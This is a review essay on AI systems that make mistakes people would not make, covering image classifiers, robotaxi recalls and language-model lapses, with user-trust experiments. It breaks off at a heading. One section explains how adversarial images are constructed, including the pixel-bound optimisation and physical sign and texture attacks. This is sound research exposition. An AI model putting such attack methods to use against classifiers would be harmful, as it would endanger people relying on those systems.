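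The larger comparison is better evidence of a trend, but the two groups were counting different things. The software classifies a mistake as serious only if it can't find an explanation, and when several explanations fit, it chooses the mildest. For example, labeling a desk "desktop computer" when there is no computer on it counts as explained because the two often appear together, but the mistake might still baffle a person. The software also found no explanation for 62 mistakes that the human panel had explained. A fall in unexplained mistakes is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that absurd mistakes are disappearing at the same rate.

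Another approach is to measure how far a wrong label is from the right one. Vasudevan and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a family tree. Labels that share a parent are one step apart, and labels that share only a grandparent are two steps apart. The panel had judged 81% of the mistakes one step away to be confusions between similar things, compared with 54% of those three steps away.

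Distance in the tree is therefore a rough guide to how reasonable a mistake looks. It misleads when things look alike but have different uses or origins. "Goblet" and "vase" are four steps apart, although anyone might confuse them in a photograph. Peychev and colleagues avoided this problem by making their own groups of labels that an untrained person could reasonably mix up. Their method fits the definition of a non-humanlike mistake better, though it relies on the researchers' guesses about people rather than on people's actual answers.

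### Do failures rise with human difficulty?

Schneier and Sanders described the errors of language models as scattered rather than clustered where a task gets hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues had already tested something close to this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). They gave 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 sums, anagrams, geography questions, science questions and text-editing tasks. They also asked people how hard such tasks were, and used the answers to score each task from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and unscrambling the 16 letters of "acknowledgements" scored 97.

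The models did get worse as the tasks got harder for people, which suggests that "scattered" is too strong a word for their errors. But Zhou and colleagues almost never found a level of difficulty below which a model was reliable. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% on even the easiest tasks. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy tasks except for near-perfect results on some easy science questions.

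Two models with the same error rate can differ in how closely their mistakes resemble a person's. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy for people and half are hard, and each model gets 5% of all the questions wrong. One model might miss none of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones, while the other misses 5% of each. A user can trust the first model on easy questions and check only its answers to the hard ones, but has to check all of the second model's answers.

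But the "easiest" tasks weren't always easy. The easiest geography question given as an example asks for the largest city within a certain distance of Toronto, and it has a difficulty of 92. A model that gets it wrong is making a mistake that most people would make. The anagrams are better evidence of strange failures, because many of them were easy.

The study's failure rates are now out of date. In an online addendum, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar lapses by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but those models are now old too, and a collection of failures can't show how common such failures are.

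Researchers now often describe this mixture of strengths and weaknesses as a "jagged frontier". Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, define it as failing at tasks people find easy while succeeding at ones they find hard. They cite models that miscount the letters in common words but can summarise vast amounts of text. A simple score for this pattern would need two numbers, the failure rate on tasks that nearly everyone passes and the success rate on tasks that nearly everyone fails. An overall correlation between model performance and human difficulty can hide the first number, because a few failures on very easy tasks barely change the correlation.

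Some recent work finds that language models make rather human reasoning errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday problems about cause and effect. People and models both did well on a sentence about soup when the right answer was "warmer", but badly when the soup was on the table and the right answer was "colder". The models also closely resembled each other in which problems they got wrong.

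*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports a similar result for harder reasoning tasks, which people got right only about 60% of the time. The models' errors fell into much the same categories as people's, but presentation order affected the models less strongly and less consistently.

These findings count against the idea that language models' mistakes are entirely unlike people's. However, the comparison of error categories covered only the 56 tasks on which both people and models made at least one mistake. That is sensible for comparing how the two groups go wrong, but it excludes any task that every person got right and a model got wrong, which is the clearest case of a mistake no human would make.

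### Severity, rare cases and behaviour over time

None of these measures takes account of harm. Kappa gives every error the same weight. Grading errors by distance in a label hierarchy can be misleading, because a poisonous mushroom and an edible one may be close together. The panel classed mistakes as major if they were obvious, even if they were harmless, such as calling dough a jigsaw puzzle. Someone would have to estimate separately how much harm each mistake could do, which depends on where the machine is used.

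Rare mistakes are hard to catch with any test of practical size. If a machine makes a certain absurd mistake once in 10,000 cases, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen cases has about a 90% chance of missing it. A random sample of photographs is also unlikely to contain an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model misjudges it while most people do not. Researchers can search deliberately for strange failures, but finding them doesn't show how often they will happen in use.

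The people in the picture experiments also worked under unusual conditions. They had a fifth of a second to look, often at a badly distorted image. Wolff and colleagues point out that with more time people would make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of those would come from lapses of attention and slips of the hand. The experiments therefore show a lot about how people misread a glimpse, but less about what a competent person would do with time to look, which is the comparison that matters for a closed lane or a flooded road.

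These measures also reduce behaviour to single answers. Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the pictures for each person, so that mistakes people make when they tire near the end don't create a false impression of agreement. This makes the test fairer, but it removes a pattern that Schneier and Sanders consider typical of human error.

Kappa requires the person and the machine to face exactly the same cases. This is easy to arrange with photographs, but driving is a series of connected decisions. The Cruise car's strange mistake, for example, came only after it had hit the pedestrian. If a car pulls away where a person would have stayed put, the two are in different situations a second later and can no longer be compared on the same case.

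## Why do machines fail at things people find easy?

Developers usually train a model by adjusting it until it gives the right answers on a large set of examples. This process doesn't require the model to reach its answers the way a person would. The model can score well by using patterns no person would think of, and then fail when those patterns stop holding.

That explains many of the strange mistakes that image classifiers make. It explains less about driverless cars, which also go wrong because a situation is rare or depends on what other people mean.

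### Adversarial examples

The best-known adversarial examples are pictures with changes too small for people to notice. In the standard example, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then labels it a gibbon after a change too small for an ordinary image file to store.

A digital picture is a list of numbers, each between 0 and 255, giving the amount of red, green or blue at each point. Call the original list X. An attacker chooses a wrong label y and searches for a new list X′ that makes the model's probability for y as high as possible, subject to a limit:

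|X′ᵢ − Xᵢ| ≤ ε for every number i in the picture

The attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε, which is usually much smaller than 255. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to find these changes. Changing a pixel shifts the model's probabilities a little, so the attacker works out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value helps, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats.

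Tiny changes to a picture can flip a network's answer because there are so many of them. *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images* lists several proposed explanations, one of which is that these networks behave almost linearly, so a label's score is roughly a weighted sum of the numbers in the picture. Suppose there are 150,000 numbers and every weight has size w, some positive and some negative. An attacker who moves each number by ε in the direction that raises the score will add 150,000 × ε × w to it. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the score by only about 387 × ε × w (387 is the square root of 150,000). The attack is therefore hundreds of times stronger than random noise that looks much the same to a person.

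This arithmetic doesn't explain why a model would give any weight to patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it does so because the patterns work. They define a feature as any number f(x) that one can compute from a picture x, such as how furry it looks. With two possible labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the right label:

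average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ allowed:

average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) > 0

Some features help a model recognize ordinary pictures, but an attacker can manipulate them to make the model fail. Standard training doesn't distinguish these features from ones that hold up under attack, because both raise accuracy.

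To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and altered each picture slightly until a standard model gave it a randomly chosen label. They then changed the picture's label to match, so a picture of a dog might now be labelled a ship. To a person, the new collection looked mislabelled. Yet a new model trained only on this collection got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a model trained normally.

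The alterations could have slightly strengthened visible features, which may explain a little of that success. In a harder version, the researchers gave every picture in a category the same wrong label, so anything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. The new model still scored 43.7%.

This is strong evidence that some of the patterns behind adversarial examples are real regularities in photographs, though it doesn't cover every case, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular model rather than any useful pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a truly useful feature should remain useful when a model learns by a different method, a harder test than Ilyas and colleagues set.

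The main remedy is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on the most damaging allowed version of each picture instead of the original. This makes the model less likely to rely on fragile features, but those features also help it classify pictures correctly. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that networks trained without them were harder to fool but less accurate on natural photographs. Ilyas and colleagues show that this trade-off isn't inevitable in theory, since a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust in some artificial problems. Developers also have to decide in advance which changes to guard against, and if they only consider small changes to each pixel, the training won't cover changes such as adding a sticker.

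### Can people see what the machine sees?

Adversarial examples seem alien because we assume that no person would give the machine's answer. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested this assumption with 48 meaningless patterns that a classifier had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob that it called a bagel. When people were shown the machine's label and a random alternative and asked to guess which one the machine had chosen, they were right 74% of the time. They also beat chance with altered digits and with photographs that had a patch of noise in one corner.

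Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the results and found much weaker agreement than the headline figures implied. Zhou and Firestone had reported that 88% of people agreed with the machine more often than chance when choosing among all 48 labels. But a person could count towards that 88% by matching the machine on as few as two of the 48 pictures, and the average was about five. The last row of the table comes from a new experiment by Dujmović and colleagues, and the other rows come from their reanalysis.

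| What people chose between | Matched the machine | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's label and a random one | 74% | 50% |
| The machine's first and second choices | 62% | 50% |
| 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Nine digits, for an altered digit | 16% | 11% |
| Four labels for things that look alike | 28.5% | 25% |

In the new experiment, people saw an orange curve that the classifier had called a volcano, and chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". They picked the classifier's label barely more often than if they had guessed, though the classifier was more than 99% confident in its answers. When the alternatives for the same pictures were random, people picked its label about half the time. Their success therefore depended a lot on having implausible options to rule out.

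Dujmović and colleagues have the stronger argument, but Zhou and Firestone give a good reason why the machine's answers look so silly. People distinguish between something that looks like a dog, as a cloud can, and something that appears to be a dog. The classifier had to choose a label from its list and could not answer "none of these".

Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see the gibbon in the panda picture. Other researchers have tested whether subtler changes affect people at all. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each and asked, for example, whether each was a cat or a dog. The changes were visible but too slight to alter what an unhurried viewer would think the picture showed, and they swayed people's choices towards the label they were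 designed to produce. To check that the changes weren't simply making the pictures harder to see, the researchers also tested pictures with the same pattern of changes added upside down.

Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two nearly identical versions of one picture, such as a photograph with no cat in it, and asked with no time limit which was more like a cat. Even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on the scale of 255, people chose the version that the attacker had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance. Across three experiments with nearly 400 people each, the bias averaged roughly 4 to 6 percentage points above chance, and it grew with the size of the change.

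The pattern that fools the machine isn't completely invisible to people. But an image change that shifts people's forced guesses from 50% to 56% can make a classifier switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. This kind of attack can make a classifier mistake an elephant for a clock, which people don't do when they have time to look.

### Road signs

Invisible changes to a road sign would be a poor way to make a driverless car misread it, for example by reading a speed limit of 45 as 75. Zhou and Firestone note that slightly rotating or resizing a picture altered this way is usually enough for the machine to identify it correctly again. Citing a 2017 study by Lu and colleagues, they judge that a car photographing such a picture on the road would almost certainly not be fooled.

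Visible changes fool machines more reliably. Zhou and Firestone cite a 2018 study by Eykholt and colleagues as evidence that an attacker could change how an autonomous vehicle reads a street sign. Other researchers have designed textures for solid objects that make a classifier mistake an orange for a power drill, even from several angles.

These tests show that an attack can still work through a camera and from a different viewpoint. Misleading a whole car is harder, because a car sees a sign many times as it approaches and may have the speed limit on a map. Tampering is also a poor explanation for the strange mistakes already on the public record. Waymo, for example, blamed its own software for the closed-lane incidents.

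### Shortcuts: texture, background and other easy cues

Models also fail on pictures that nobody has altered. One common reason is shortcut learning, in which a model learns a rule that works on its training examples but fails on others. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) gives the example of Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs in which pictures of horses carried a tag naming their source. A network could learn to look for the tag instead of the horse. Testing it on more photographs from the same collection wouldn't reveal the problem, because the horse pictures there would have the tag too.

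Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many seemingly separate failures of machine learning are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. They also suggest that animals and people may learn shortcuts. To guard against something similar in their own experiment, Elsayed and colleagues removed cat and dog photographs with large green lawns, because nearly all of them showed dogs and people might have answered by color alone. Unlike a machine that has learned such a shortcut, a person with more than a fraction of a second to look can tell a lawn from a dog.

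Texture is the most studied shortcut. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) gives the example of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly see a cat, but many classifiers label it an elephant because of the skin. Classifiers also learn odder associations, such as polka dots with shower curtains.

One remedy is to add training pictures with altered textures, which makes shape the more dependable cue. According to *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning* (2025), this encourages networks to use shape, but texture is only one case of a wider problem. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* supports this, finding that even in tasks where texture is the right cue, networks base most of their decisions on a few coarse patterns, although finer detail would predict the answer better. Networks seem to learn whatever cue is simplest, so if one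 shortcut is removed, they may just use another.

Other researchers retrain only a network's last layer, which turns the information extracted by the earlier layers into an answer. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) cites this work as evidence that the earlier layers and the last layer can play separate roles. A network may have extracted the information it needs and still base its answer on other information it extracted.

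A more ambitious approach is to teach models which things people consider alike. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) trained a "teacher" model to imitate people's choices when they pick the odd one out of three pictures. They used the teacher to generate the same kind of choices for a much larger set of photographs, then trained other models on those choices. Before this training, one model placed lizards close to some plants and fruit because of their texture, color or background. Afterward, it placed them near other animals.

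The improvement was largest for comparisons between very different kinds of things. The original models matched the most common human choice in 36% to 57% of these cases, where guessing would give 33%. The retrained models reached 66% to 69%. They were also less certain on comparisons that people took longer over, a pattern the original models hardly showed. This could be useful in practice, because a machine that is less certain where people hesitate would be easier to supervise.

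Retraining also improved every model's accuracy, by as much as 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong and people handle better. Muttenthaler and colleagues published the work in a journal in November 2025, and it is probably the best evidence that making a model more humanlike can also make it better. The work doesn't directly show that the remaining mistakes were humanlike.

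### Rare situations and what other people mean

When a police officer waves a robotaxi through a red light, the car has to break a rule it must otherwise obey. Hogan argues that this is the hard part of driving for a robotaxi, because driving is social as well as rule-based. Drivers wave each other on, look at faces to judge who has noticed them, and work out their own order when the lights fail. He notes, for example, that the person waving might not be a police officer, or might direct the car onto a highway it isn't allowed to use.

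Such situations are also rare. Suppose a car meets a police traffic break once in a million miles. A fleet that has driven 60 million miles will have met about 60, on different roads and in different traffic, which gives it few examples to learn from. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year will probably never have met one, but copes with the first because they already know what police officers do and can guess why one might be weaving across the road with lights flashing.

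Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a Waymo car that met a traffic break in November, edged towards a gap near the patrol cars, hesitated, and eventually settled back into line. The system may have detected the patrol cars without representing what the officers were using them to do, though a video can't confirm this.

An improvised lane closure is hard for similar reasons. Workers place cones by hand, so the layout varies, and the car's map still shows an open lane. Recognising the cones isn't always enough, because the software also has to rank them against its other goals. In both the closed-lane and the school-bus recalls, a sensible aim (avoiding other hazards, or not holding up a bus) could override a more important one. Engineers can give cones higher priority, but that could be wrong when an officer waves traffic into the coned-off lane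 to get it past a crash.

As part of its remedy in the summer of 2026, Waymo improved its cars' recognition of cones. According to NHTSA, it also improved how cars in work zones respond to emergency vehicles, flagged planned closures ahead of time, and made more use of remote staff when a car had entered one. Flagging helps only with closures that are planned and reported. Remote staff can supply the judgment the cars lack, but they can also become a bottleneck, as they did in the San Francisco power cut. Despite these changes, cars were entering closed lanes again by October.

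Hogan expects the cars to learn such things "recall by recall". That is plausible for situations that recur, especially since one car's mistake can lead to a fix for every car in the fleet, but it is a slow way to handle situations that are each new.

### Language models, wording and familiarity

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a huge amount of writing. It trains far more on common names, phrases and questions than on rare ones, so a question that is trivial for a person can be hard for the model if it is an unusual variation on something familiar. Schneier and Sanders give the example of models guessing a familiar place name such as "America" when asked about a less familiar place. They compare this to how people tend to say the first thing that comes to mind.

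Language models can miscount the letters in a common word because of how they receive text. Software first cuts the text into chunks, often whole words or large parts of words, and gives the model a number for each chunk. A person counting the r's in "strawberry" can see them, but the model receives only a few numbers and has to have learned how each chunk is spelled.

A model can now avoid miscounting letters by writing the word out letter by letter before counting, or by writing a line of code to count them. Current models can write far more complicated programs than that, but they might still answer without taking the extra step.

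Models also used to recall the beginning and end of long documents better than the middle. By early 2025, Schneier and Sanders reported that this had improved because developers had trained models on more examples of finding information throughout long texts. Asking a model to check its own work helps to some extent with mistakes more generally, but they warn that a model can also produce a plausible-sounding explanation for a ridiculous answer.

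When a model stops making a famous mistake, that is weak evidence that the cause is gone. Once many people have asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the right answer appears all over the web and in later training data. A fairer test would use new words and reworded questions that are just as easy for people.

### Do errors become more humanlike as models improve?

Image classifiers seem to be catching up with people, up to a point. Veerabadran and colleagues, summarising earlier research, say that larger models and training sets have narrowed the gap on distorted pictures, and that machines now do better than people on some kinds of noise. The same research found that people and machines still made systematically different errors. Error consistency between machines and people has also risen since 2020, but not to the human level.

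Models' internal representations of pictures also have a lot in common with ours. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that networks with very different designs learn a shared set of features, and that these features best match human brain activity. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, from July 2026, reports that networks of various designs and sizes can match people's judgments of shapes well. *MAME*, an August 2026 study that used people's feedback to explore which image changes they notice, found good agreement on high-level features and poor agreement on low-level ones. That fits the finding by Wolff and colleagues that blurring the pictures brought a model's errors closer to people's.

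Similar representations don't guarantee similar mistakes, however, and there is reason to doubt that progress alone will remove the remaining differences. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested two large general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on their odd-one-out task. Both roughly matched or slightly beat the better of the original vision models, but did clearly worse than the much more specialised models that had learned from human judgments. The older language models that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested had also improved mostly on harder tasks.

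Ilyas and colleagues' account also predicts that models trained only for accuracy will remain strange in some ways, because they learn to use any pattern that helps. Muttenthaler and colleagues' models became more humanlike and more accurate together, which seems to contradict this, but many of their gains came on unfamiliar or deliberately difficult pictures. Patterns that people can't see may help most when new pictures closely resemble the training set, and cause errors when they don't.

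Strange mistakes can also become a larger share of a model's errors even as their number falls. Suppose an early version makes 100 errors in a test, 10 of them strange, and a later version makes 20, 5 of them strange. The number of strange errors has halved, but their share has risen from 10% to 25%. Image classifiers seem to have avoided this rise, judging by Peychev and colleagues' results. Outsiders can't calculate the share for driverless cars from crash statistics alone.

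## Do such mistakes cost more trust than ordinary ones?

In experiments with maths problems, chatbots and automated advisers, people generally lost more confidence in a machine after it failed at something easy or gave a bizarre answer than after it made a more understandable mistake. In some of these experiments, they also became less willing to use the machine. But many of the effects were modest, and one careful experiment found no clear effect on how much people would pay to use a tool. No one seems to have tested this directly with driverless cars.

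### Two claims that are easy to confuse

People may judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people saw humans and algorithms make the same mistake. Participants lost confidence in the algorithms more quickly and then preferred human advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

That comparison is between a human and a machine that make the same mistake. To find out whether strange mistakes reduce trust more than ordinary ones, researchers have to compare different mistakes by the same kind of machine. Suppose one robotaxi misjudges a gap in traffic and another drives into a coned-off lane. Algorithm aversion predicts that each will lose more trust than a human taxi driver would for the same mistake, but it gives no reason to expect one robotaxi to lose more trust than the other.

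Algorithm aversion isn't universal either. Most of the studies that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues reviewed found it, but some found that people took advice more readily from a machine. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students, found little evidence that students rated a tutor's feedback much differently depending on whether they thought the tutor was a person or an AI. Students may still explain the mistakes differently. One attributed an AI's grading mistake to its limited memory, while another attributed a grading mistake to ordinary human fallibility.

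Blame follows a different pattern again. In a series of experiments, people read about imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. If only one of them had made a mistake, people mainly blamed that one, whether human or machine. If both had, people blamed the human more, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first two experiments. Machines got more of the blame when they were driving alone.

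This doesn't contradict algorithm aversion, because someone can blame the driver for a crash and still decide never to get into that kind of car. It also doesn't show whether people assign extra blame for strange mistakes, because the experiments varied who was driving and who made the mistake, but not how easily a competent driver would have avoided the mistake.

### Failures on easy tasks

Researchers can test the effect of strangeness by giving people equally accurate machines that fail on different cases. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) did this with sentences in which shoppers described a laptop or a jacket they wanted. Some sentences were easy to sort, such as one asking for lots of pockets and a hood. Others were impossible to sort, such as one in which the shopper said only that they were going to buy a new cheap one.

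The researchers made up the output of several classifiers and showed each of their 225 participants the output of one. Three of the classifiers were right 73% of the time, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences, another on difficult sentences and the third on impossible ones. Of these three, people judged the one that got easy sentences wrong to be the least accurate and the one that got impossible sentences wrong to be the most accurate.

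This result may reflect how many mistakes people noticed rather than a dislike of strange ones. Nobody can tell that a classifier has got an impossible sentence wrong, so people may have noticed more of the mistakes on easy sentences. Papenmeier and colleagues predicted the effect for this reason. People also gave an error-free classifier lower ratings when its sentences included ambiguous ones, so they were probably counting some correct answers as wrong.

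Easy failures also reduced trust in two experiments where people used an automated aid to detect targets. Those whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less on difficult trials and disagreed with it more often than those whose aid failed only on difficult ones. They also performed worse overall. It made little difference whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) told people when a machine had failed, so that its mistakes would not go unnoticed. They used 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests, and measured how hard the problems were for humans by giving them to adults online. The 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the average person. It did about equally well on the problems people found easy and the ones they found hard.

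The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's performance didn't expect this. They thought it would solve about 90% of the easiest problems and about 65% of the hardest, assuming that what is hard for people is also hard for a machine. This assumption is called human projection.

In the next part of the experiment, participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a particular hard problem. They then saw whether it had solved a different problem, and gave a new estimate for the first one. Their estimates fell further when ChatGPT had failed an easy problem than when it had failed a hard one. About 9% of people had failed the easy problems and 77% had failed the hard ones. For a gap that large, the estimated extra drop after an easy failure is about 5 percentage points.

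When other participants made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person, the extra penalty for an easy failure was about 11 points. The groups were too small to be sure that people penalize each other more than ChatGPT for easy failures, but the results show no sign of a special intolerance for strange mistakes by machines. People seem to have judged ChatGPT much as they would judge a person, for whom failing an easy problem is a bad sign.

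Surprising successes also raised people's estimates, which rose about 13 points more when ChatGPT solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one. Some of this difference may be because people were predicting its performance on another hard problem, which made success on a hard one especially relevant. Still, a machine with jagged performance could gain as much trust from surprising successes as it loses from surprising failures, if people see both.

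### Taking advice from a strange adviser

A machine that people think less of can still influence them. In the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 305 participants only supplied data on which cases people find hard, and the other 596 received advice from an artificial adviser. Besides predicting whether defendants would commit new crimes, some judged whether a person in a photograph was over 21, and others judged whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again.

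Each participant judged 50 cases, answering once before and once after seeing the adviser's answer. After each of the first 25 cases, they found out whether they and the adviser had been right, so they could learn what sort of mistakes it made. For the last 25, they got no feedback, but gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one.

On average, people rated the adviser with humanlike errors as 6 percentage points more accurate than the one with strange errors, although the two were equally accurate. They also found it more predictable, by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Participants whose adviser made errors at random thought it more accurate and more useful than the strange adviser, and about as accurate and useful as the humanlike one. In these ratings, people seem to have penalised strange errors rather than given credit for humanlike ones.

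What they did with the advice was more complicated:

| | Humanlike errors | Strange errors |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions where the adviser disagreed with the person's first answer | 26% | 57% |
| Decisions where the person then switched to the adviser's answer | 11% | 15% |
| Share of opposing advice that people took | 43% | 26% |

Each piece of opposing advice was much less persuasive if it came from the strange adviser, but people received more than twice as much opposing advice from that adviser. Those who used the strange adviser also ended up slightly more accurate.

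Loss of trust may explain only part of the gap between 43% and 26%. The humanlike adviser nearly always gave the answer that most people would give, so anyone who disagreed with it was usually in the minority and may already have been unsure of their answer. The strange adviser often contradicted people on cases that nearly everyone gets right, where they had good reason to be confident. Some people would have rejected that advice whoever gave it.

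### Equally useless answers from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested the other kind of strange mistake, an answer that almost no person would give.

They used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey picks its replies from a stock of answers that people have checked, so the answers are sound, but it sometimes picks the answer to a different question. When asked which car seat to buy, for example, it might explain where in the car to put one, or it might discuss brands of baby food. Neither reply helps, but it is easier to imagine a person making the first mistake.

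The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which two users had asked the same question in different words and both got useless answers. Parents rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but they estimated that a reasonable person would be much more likely to misunderstand the question in one of the two ways than in the other.

In the main experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents each read five conversations. The first three contained good answers and were the same for everyone. The last two contained useless answers, which were reasonable misunderstandings for half of the participants and unreasonable ones for the rest. Everyone then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles.

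Forty-nine percent of those who had seen the reasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen the unreasonable ones. Stated trust had fallen in both groups after the useless answers, but it had fallen 75% more in the second. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked the chatbot a question.

This is probably the best evidence that strange mistakes reduce trust in a machine more than ordinary ones do. The experiment kept the usefulness of the answers nearly constant and measured what people chose as well as what they said. The figures for later use are much weaker than those for the choice of link, because they represent only about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other. The experiment also used only five pairs of conversations, and something else about those ten answers might have put people off.

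The order of the conversations may have mattered too, since both failures came immediately before the choice. A strange mistake followed by a month of good answers might have much less effect.

### An experiment that found no clear effect

Anthis and colleagues expected the same pattern with an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They registered their predictions in advance and recruited 577 American adults. Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

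Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the diagram correctly. The experimenters picked a random price each time, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. This means it makes sense to bid what the chance is worth, so someone who thinks the tool will succeed half the time should bid 25 cents.

People bid less after seeing more failures. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. But it hardly mattered whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy ones and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

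Strangeness may still affect bids. The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of about five cents, and their results are compatible with a real difference of around three. Two extra failures lowered bids by only two or three cents, so an easy failure could lower bids noticeably more than a hard one without this experiment detecting it. But the results count against a very large effect, such as easy failures lowering bids several times as much as hard ones.

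The tool's failures on "hard" diagrams may also have seemed fairly strange. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. A competent adult could draw either, though the seven boxes would take longer. By the definition used here, nearly all of the tool's failures might have been non-humanlike, in which case the experiment compared very strange mistakes with fairly strange ones.

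Easy failures did have some effect on what people said. Participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the task, and their ratings changed less favorably after easy failures than after hard ones. The evidence is thin, because the difference is statistically significant by the usual standard only if one assumes in advance that easy failures could not have improved people's opinions. If the effect is real, failures by one diagram tool made people think less of AI in general.

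### Why the results might differ

Some of the disagreement arises because people's actions don't always match their stated opinions. Failures on easy tasks lowered people's opinions in the diagram experiment without clearly lowering their bids, and the strange adviser got worse ratings but changed more decisions. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because the parents who saw unreasonable answers did choose the chatbot less often.

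How much people knew about the machine's overall performance may matter more. In the diagram experiment, participants saw a summary of the ten attempts, including the percentage that had failed, before they bid, so they could learn little more about their chance of winning 50 cents from the type of failure. The parents had only five conversations to judge from and no success rate, so an absurd answer could have made them suspect that the chatbot had many other failings.

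A strange pattern of errors may also be harmless if it is easy to learn. Anthis and colleagues give the example of calculators, which are very unlike people but are relied on by everyone without hesitation. In their experiment, the tool failed on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, and participants saw its attempts in order of difficulty. Someone who noticed that it failed on simple diagrams could have bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving their average bid about the same. A chatbot's unreasonable answers give users no such rule. The researchers suggest testing this by making the tool's failures random, or by linking them to something obscure, such as unusual characters in the labels.

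Explanations could help in a similar way. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* cites a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people quickly lost trust in an automated aid when they saw it make mistakes, but trusted and relied on it more if they knew why it made them. A user who knows that Dewey matches questions to a fixed list of answers would probably find the baby food less alarming.

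People who know more about AI may already expect it to fail in odd ways. In the diagram experiment, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five failures on easy tasks than after five on hard ones, but those who followed AI more closely did not. The researchers hadn't predicted this difference and found it among many comparisons, though they corrected for that. If it holds up, strange mistakes could reduce trust less as people get used to AI, and older experiments could show a larger loss of trust than would occur today.

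Stakes probably matter as well. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images. In most groups the AI made one mistake, a false alarm that was either serious or minor.

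Trust averaged 3.03 out of 5 in the groups assigned to serious mistakes and 3.27 in those assigned to minor ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. The differences between individual groups were statistically clear only in the military setting. The low trust when a serious mistake came last supports the worry that the parenting experiment exaggerated the effect by putting the failures at the end.

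Freel and colleagues varied how serious the mistakes were, not how strange, but some participants connected the two. One said that the AI's mistake could have killed people in "a scenario where a human would not have made that mistake". High stakes may make people care more about whether a person would have done better, but this experiment can't show that. Stakes also can't explain all the differences between the studies, because little is at stake in choosing a link to a chatbot.

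### Does it help if the machine seems less human?

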